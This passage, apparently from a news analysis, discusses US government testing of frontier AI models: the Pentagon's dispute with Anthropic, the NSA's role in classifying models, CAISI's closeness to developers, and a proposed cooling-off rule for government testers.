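The Pentagon had a reasonable argument that elected officials and the law should decide how the armed forces fight, and that commanders can't rely on software whose maker may veto a mission. Anthropic argued that current models aren't reliable enough to choose targets without a human, and that AI makes surveillance possible on a scale that existing law didn't anticipate. The Pentagon could have bought from another company, but it used the supply-chain risk label, which is meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems and can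 deter other customers too.

The dispute affects testing because the NSA, which decides whether Anthropic's next model is a "covered frontier model," is part of the Defense Department, which blacklisted the company. Cooperation continued, and Anthropic renegotiated its testing agreement with CAISI in the following months. But a developer that hands over a model without safeguards needs to know that officials will use it only for tests. The June order calls for limits on use, and a contract could bar agencies from using a test copy in operations or in a purchasing dispute.

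Other critics worry that the government is too close to the companies. CAISI depends on developers for access, hires from them and can't make them do anything. Logan Koepke of the civil rights nonprofit Upturn asked what role is left for government testing if the largest companies also run their own evaluations and hire their own evaluators. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The agencies that protect those interests have little part in testing.

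American law partly addresses the problem of staff moving between bank regulators and banks. A senior examiner who has been responsible for a particular bank can't take a paid job there for a year after leaving the government. A similar rule would reduce the temptation for CAISI's testers to please a future employer. It would also make Kratsios's tours of duty less attractive, because a researcher who tested all five leading developers could not work for any of them for a year. CAISI could limit this effect by assigning each tester to only two or three companies, if it had enough testers.
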